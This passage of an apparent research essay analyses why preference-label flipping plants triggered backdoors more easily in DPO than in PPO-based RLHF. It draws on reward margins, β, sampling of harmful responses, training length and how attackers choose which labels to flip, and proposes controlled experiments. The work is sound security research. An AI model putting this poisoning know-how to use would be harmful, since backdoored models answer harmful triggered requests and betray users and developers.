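Smoothing could still matter by changing the size of the scores. Rando and Tramèr found that the margins by which the reward model wrongly preferred harmful answers grew with the poisoning rate. PPO is sensitive to the size of these margins, whereas an accuracy test counts each wrong preference as one mistake, whatever its margin. Suppose a policy refuses triggered requests 999 times in 1,000 and β is 0.1. If the reward model prefers the harmful answer by 0.2, the exact solution complies with 0.7 percent of requests. With a margin of 0.8, it complies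 with 75 percent.

So a reward model can rank most triggered pairs wrongly and still leave the policy safe, which fits what happened at 4 percent. But DPO needs a large margin too, and in this example a DPO margin of 0.2 would produce the same 0.7 percent. Small margins at low poisoning rates explain why weak attacks fail, but they explain a difference between the pipelines only if DPO's margins grow faster, for example because DPO trains on the labels for longer.

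A reward model could protect the policy more completely if it were unable to represent the trigger. Shi and colleagues proved that DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is limited, and their proof holds whether or not the preferences are good. If an attacker's flips define the preferences, that advantage means DPO does more of what the attacker wants, while a limited reward model hinders the attack. This can't have been what protected Rando and Tramèr's policies, because their reward models learned the trigger easily.

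In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a higher poisoning rate both corrupted the reward model more and added more triggered prompts to PPO. Two further runs could separate these effects. One would pair the reward model from the 0.5 percent dataset with the PPO prompts from the 5 percent dataset, and the other would do the reverse. If the policy stayed safe only in the first run, the reward model's small margins would be the likely reason.

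### The KL penalty and the effect of β

Both pipelines start from an objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. In theory, this penalty affects both exact solutions equally when β is the same.

In practice, PPO applies the penalty to responses that the policy generates during training. In DPO, β appears only in the margin between the two responses in each comparison, and the loss doesn't directly limit how the probability of any other text changes. A DPO run could therefore drift further from the reference policy than a PPO run with the same β. Sanderson and colleagues also gave PPO a larger β, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

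Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made DPO easier to poison, even though a lower β makes each flip weaker in the bound from Yang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the gradient the flips must cancel also changes with β.

The one-prompt example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the attacker wants a policy that writes B 80 percent of the time. The odds of A over B must then fall to one quarter, so the margin in favour of A must be −β log 4. To make that the best-fitting margin, the attacker needs

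$$K = 80 - \frac{100}{1+4^{\beta}}$$

flips. The table gives the result for three values of β, ignoring the extra λ penalty and taking the two responses' feature difference to have length 1.

| β | Gradient shift from one flip | Gradient to cancel | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 23.3 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 34 |

Each flip is ten times weaker at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, but the gradient they must cancel is about eighteen times smaller, so the attacker needs fewer flips. As β approaches zero, the number needed approaches 30, which is just enough to produce a tie. With a weak penalty, even a bare majority of false labels can move the policy far.

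The λ penalty in Yang and colleagues' model can reverse the trend. With λ = 1, the attacker needs about 61, 49 and 47 flips at the three values of β in the table, but about 59 at β = 0.05. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, so Pathmanathan and colleagues' result should hold there.

An attacker who can't outnumber the honest labels may do less visible damage when β is low. At β = 0.1, ten flips reduce A's share only from 99.9999 to 99.98 percent, whereas at β = 1 they reduce it from 80 to 70 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues, however, measured the effect of β in a triggered attack, where the attacker has the majority on triggered prompts from the start.

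The same arithmetic holds for the exact two-step solution, so differences in β can explain why some DPO runs are easier to poison than others, but not why DPO would be easier to poison than PPO. To test whether unequal penalties contributed to the measured gap, an experimenter could run both pipelines over the same range of β and compare attack success at equal measured KL divergence from the reference policy. Matching β alone wouldn't be enough, since the two algorithms can produce different divergences at the same β.

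### Responses the policy never writes

PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy generates, whereas DPO trains on both responses in every comparison, no matter how unlikely the policy is to generate them. This difference doesn't appear in the opening example because its reference policy generates A and B equally often.

Suppose instead that the reference policy produces B once in 1,000 attempts. The attacker flips 70 labels, so that 90 of the 100 now favour B, and β is 0.1. The exact solution for both pipelines is a policy that produces B almost every time. DPO trains on B in all 100 comparisons and moves towards that solution. A PPO run that draws 100 responses has a 90 percent chance of never sampling B. If it samples only A, every response gets the same score, so the scores give PPO no signal to move away from A.

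The difference also appears in the strength of the first updates. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of writing B and $\Delta$ the reward model's score for B minus its score for A. Training on the expected reward pushes the log-odds of B upwards with a strength of

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

for each prompt. A comparison that favours B pushes the same log-odds with a strength of β/2 at the start of DPO, whatever the value of $p$. If $p$ rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the push from the reward becomes about 48 times stronger, while DPO's doesn't change. Practical versions of PPO rescale rewards and updates, so the true ratio would differ, but no rescaling helps when the policy never writes B.

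If a policy complies with one in 1,000 triggered prompts and writes one response per prompt, it would write about two harmful answers to those prompts in one epoch of PPO at a 5 percent poisoning rate. At 0.5 percent, it would have an 81 percent chance of writing none. These estimates hold the compliance rate $p$ constant, but the reward model keeps rewarding refusals on the other prompts, which would push $p$ down until the policy learns to treat the trigger differently.

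This explains the joint effect of SFT and reward-model poison that Sanderson and colleagues found under PPO. Flipped labels alone make the reward model score harmful answers higher, but a policy trained to refuse produces almost none for it to reward. Poisoned SFT data alone makes the policy produce harmful answers, which a clean reward model scores low. These low scores have a strong effect while harmful answers are common, so training soon removes them. With both kinds of poison, the policy produces harmful answers and the reward model rewards them.

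This explanation also fits the attacks on answer length and entity mentions, which rewarded things the policy already produced. It may also explain why clean DPO before a poisoned PPO stage prevented the SFT backdoor from returning, since harmful answers had presumably become rare by the time PPO began.

But sampling doesn't explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted PPO poisoning even when both stages contained poison. If it had learned the SFT backdoor, its policy must have generated plenty of harmful answers early in PPO, and a corrupted reward model should have reinforced them. Perhaps a reward model of that size did not learn the trigger, in which case smoothing would explain the result. Training the small policy against a larger poisoned reward model would help test this.

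Rando and Tramèr's result at 4 percent is also hard to interpret. They poisoned the SFT data too, yet the policy still refused triggered prompts after PPO. The policy may have written compliant responses too rarely during PPO, or the reward model's margins may have been too small. Measuring how often the policy complied with triggered prompts at each stage of PPO would distinguish these possibilities. If compliance started near zero and stayed there, sampling would be the obstacle. The reward signal would be too weak if the policy complied occasionally throughout PPO but no more often over time.

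### What online training does with honest labels

Researchers have also compared online and offline training without any attacker. Training is *online* when the policy keeps generating new responses, as in PPO, and *offline* when it learns from a fixed dataset, as in ordinary DPO. Most of these comparisons change both the loss and the source of the responses, so it is hard to tell which change matters.

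Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided this problem by using the same loss, IPO, for both the online and offline versions. IPO is closely related to DPO's loss but aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. In the offline version, the policy trained on the original response pairs. In the online version, it generated its own pairs, and a preference model fitted to the original comparisons picked the winner.

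The experiments used T5 models with 770 million parameters and four datasets, including Anthropic's harmlessness data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled all the comparisons before training and evaluated the finished policies. At the same KL divergence from the SFT policy, online training generally won more often than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the best results was smaller on the harmlessness data than on the summarization or helpfulness data.

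On honest labels, then, the policy trained through a preference model ended up closer to the preferences behind the labels than one trained on the labels directly. This counts against any general claim that the two-step pipeline filters its labels. A pipeline that follows its labels more faithfully should also follow false ones more faithfully, as long as the policy can produce what they reward.

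Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting policy on all the responses in the comparisons, both winners and losers, so it could already write a wide range of them. Online training could therefore find responses to reward on either side of a comparison. Sanderson and colleagues' policies started from thousands of explicit refusals, which left online training almost no harmful responses to reward. If sampling is the main cause of the gap, flipped labels should corrupt online training much more easily from a starting point like Tang and colleagues'.

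They also asked whether online training does better simply because it covers more kinds of response. They saved every pair the policy generated during an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on them in their original order reproduced the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, though it came close to online training on the fourth, which contained votes from a public chatbot comparison site. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling made performance much worse. Evidently, the responses have to be ones the policy might generate at that point in its training.

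If fixed text is a poor substitute for the policy's own responses, as the sampling explanation assumes, it is surprising that DPO learns a backdoor so readily from a few hundred fixed harmful answers. Perhaps a backdoor is easier to learn than how to write better summaries. A refusal and a harmful answer often differ from the first few words, and once a policy has stopped refusing, it can complete the answer with what it learned before preference training.

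They also found that the *winning* responses became less probable during offline training than under the SFT policy, which supports this reading. A loss based only on relative probabilities allows such a drop. A flipped comparison may therefore work mainly by making refusals rare on triggered prompts, so that the policy writes a compliant answer other than the harmful one in the dataset. Researchers could check this by tracking the probabilities of the dataset's refusals and harmful answers during a poisoned DPO run.

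Tang and colleagues' preference models also ranked the training pairs more accurately than the policies did, getting about 70 to 90 percent right, compared with a peak of about 70 percent for offline policies. However, policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses but ranked only about half of the dataset's pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of what the final policy will write, whether it is measured on a poisoned reward model or on a DPO policy itself.

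Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage of online training to a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that on many tasks judging a response is simpler than writing one. The reward model learns the simple judgement from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple judgement. A trigger rule is also a simple judgement, so this theory gives no reason to expect online training to protect against flips. However, the theory assumes that the search succeeds, and the search may fail if the policy never writes a harmful answer.

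Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When both model classes are adequate and training is exact, generating new responses doesn't improve the final result. Online DPO can beat both standard DPO and RLHF when the reward and policy classes are equally expressive and both too limited. When only the policy class is too limited, online DPO can't make up for it, even with a more sophisticated way of choosing which responses to compare. None of these results concerns false labels, but they suggest that sampling matters because of what happens during training.

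Repeating Tang and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels would be the cleanest test of sampling's effect. The experimenter would train with the same loss online and offline, keeping β, the starting policy and the number of updates the same, and would fit the online run's preference model to the flipped comparisons. A third run would train offline on the online run's responses in shuffled order. If only the ordinary offline run acquired the backdoor, the harmful text in its dataset would be the likely cause. The original study used small models. Its design also leaves out PPO, so a separate PPO run would be needed to see whether the algorithm itself adds any resistance.

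### Training length

Part of the gap between the published figures is due to training length, since the DPO result came after five epochs and the PPO threshold after one.

An extra epoch of PPO has a different effect from an extra epoch of DPO, even at the same learning rate. The developer usually fits the reward model first and then leaves it unchanged. If the reward model scores the harmful answer higher than the harmless one by a margin $M$, PPO can multiply the odds of the harmful answer by at most $\exp(M/\beta)$. More PPO training brings the policy closer to this limit but doesn't raise it. Each further epoch of DPO trains on the flipped labels again, which widens the margin itself.

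In the earlier example, where β was 0.1 and the policy refused 999 times in 1,000, a reward margin of 0.2 limited compliance to 0.7 percent. If the optimizer behaved ideally, more PPO would not push compliance above that limit. Several more epochs of DPO, however, could widen the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 and produce 75 percent compliance. An extra epoch of DPO is therefore best compared with an extra epoch of reward-model training, rather than with more PPO, because both fit the flipped labels more closely.

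Rando and Tramèr got a weaker backdoor from two epochs of PPO at a 3 percent poisoning rate than from one epoch at 5 percent. The less corrupted reward model may have limited how strong the backdoor could get, although an unfinished training run could also explain the result.

Training length can't be the whole explanation, because Sanderson and colleagues gave both methods one epoch and still found a large gap. It could still have contributed, because one epoch of full fine-tuning may take DPO nearer to its optimum than one epoch of LoRA takes PPO, even with the higher learning rate they used to compensate.

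To isolate the effect, an experimenter could vary the number of reward-model training epochs and PPO epochs separately, keep the flipped labels, β and starting policy the same, and continue each run until the attack success rate stopped changing. If the policy eventually acquired the backdoor from flipped labels alone, PPO would have been slow to respond to the flips rather than resistant to them. If the success rate levelled off at a low value, the reward model's margins or the lack of harmful responses would be the better explanation.

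### Unequal search

Researchers have looked much harder for effective flips against DPO than against PPO. The 0.5 percent figure for DPO comes from the best of several selection methods, while Rando and Tramèr tried only one method in the full PPO pipeline, at a single poisoning rate.

People have tried more attacks on DPO than on reward-model pipelines. The lowest flip rate known to work can only fall as people try more attacks, so it would look lower for DPO even if the two pipelines were equally vulnerable. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no extra weakness in DPO when labels were flipped at random, which involves no search for an effective attack.

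The method for selecting which labels to flip also suited DPO better. It ranked comparisons using a DPO model trained on the clean data, so the ranking reflected what DPO would learn. Reward-gap selection reflects what a reward model learns about the dataset's responses, but PPO depends on how that model scores the responses the policy generates. The comparisons that most affect those scores are not necessarily the ones with the largest gaps.

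Perhaps also no selection method would help much against PPO. If a policy never writes harmful answers, even a thoroughly reversed reward model would have no harmful answers to reward. More searching would then lower PPO's threshold only for behaviours the policy already shows, or for models with some poison in their SFT data.

Unequal search could explain much of the difference between 0.5 and 4 percent, because that comparison is between selected flips and random ones. It can't explain the gap Sanderson and colleagues found, since they used random flips in both pipelines. A fair test would select two equal-sized lists of comparisons to flip, one using a clean DPO model and the other using a clean reward model, then train both pipelines with each list flipped and with a random list flipped. If each pipeline were most vulnerable to the list chosen with its own kind of model, much of DPO's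 apparent weakness would come from the choice of attack. If DPO failed after fewer flips on all three lists, the cause would have to be the training itself.
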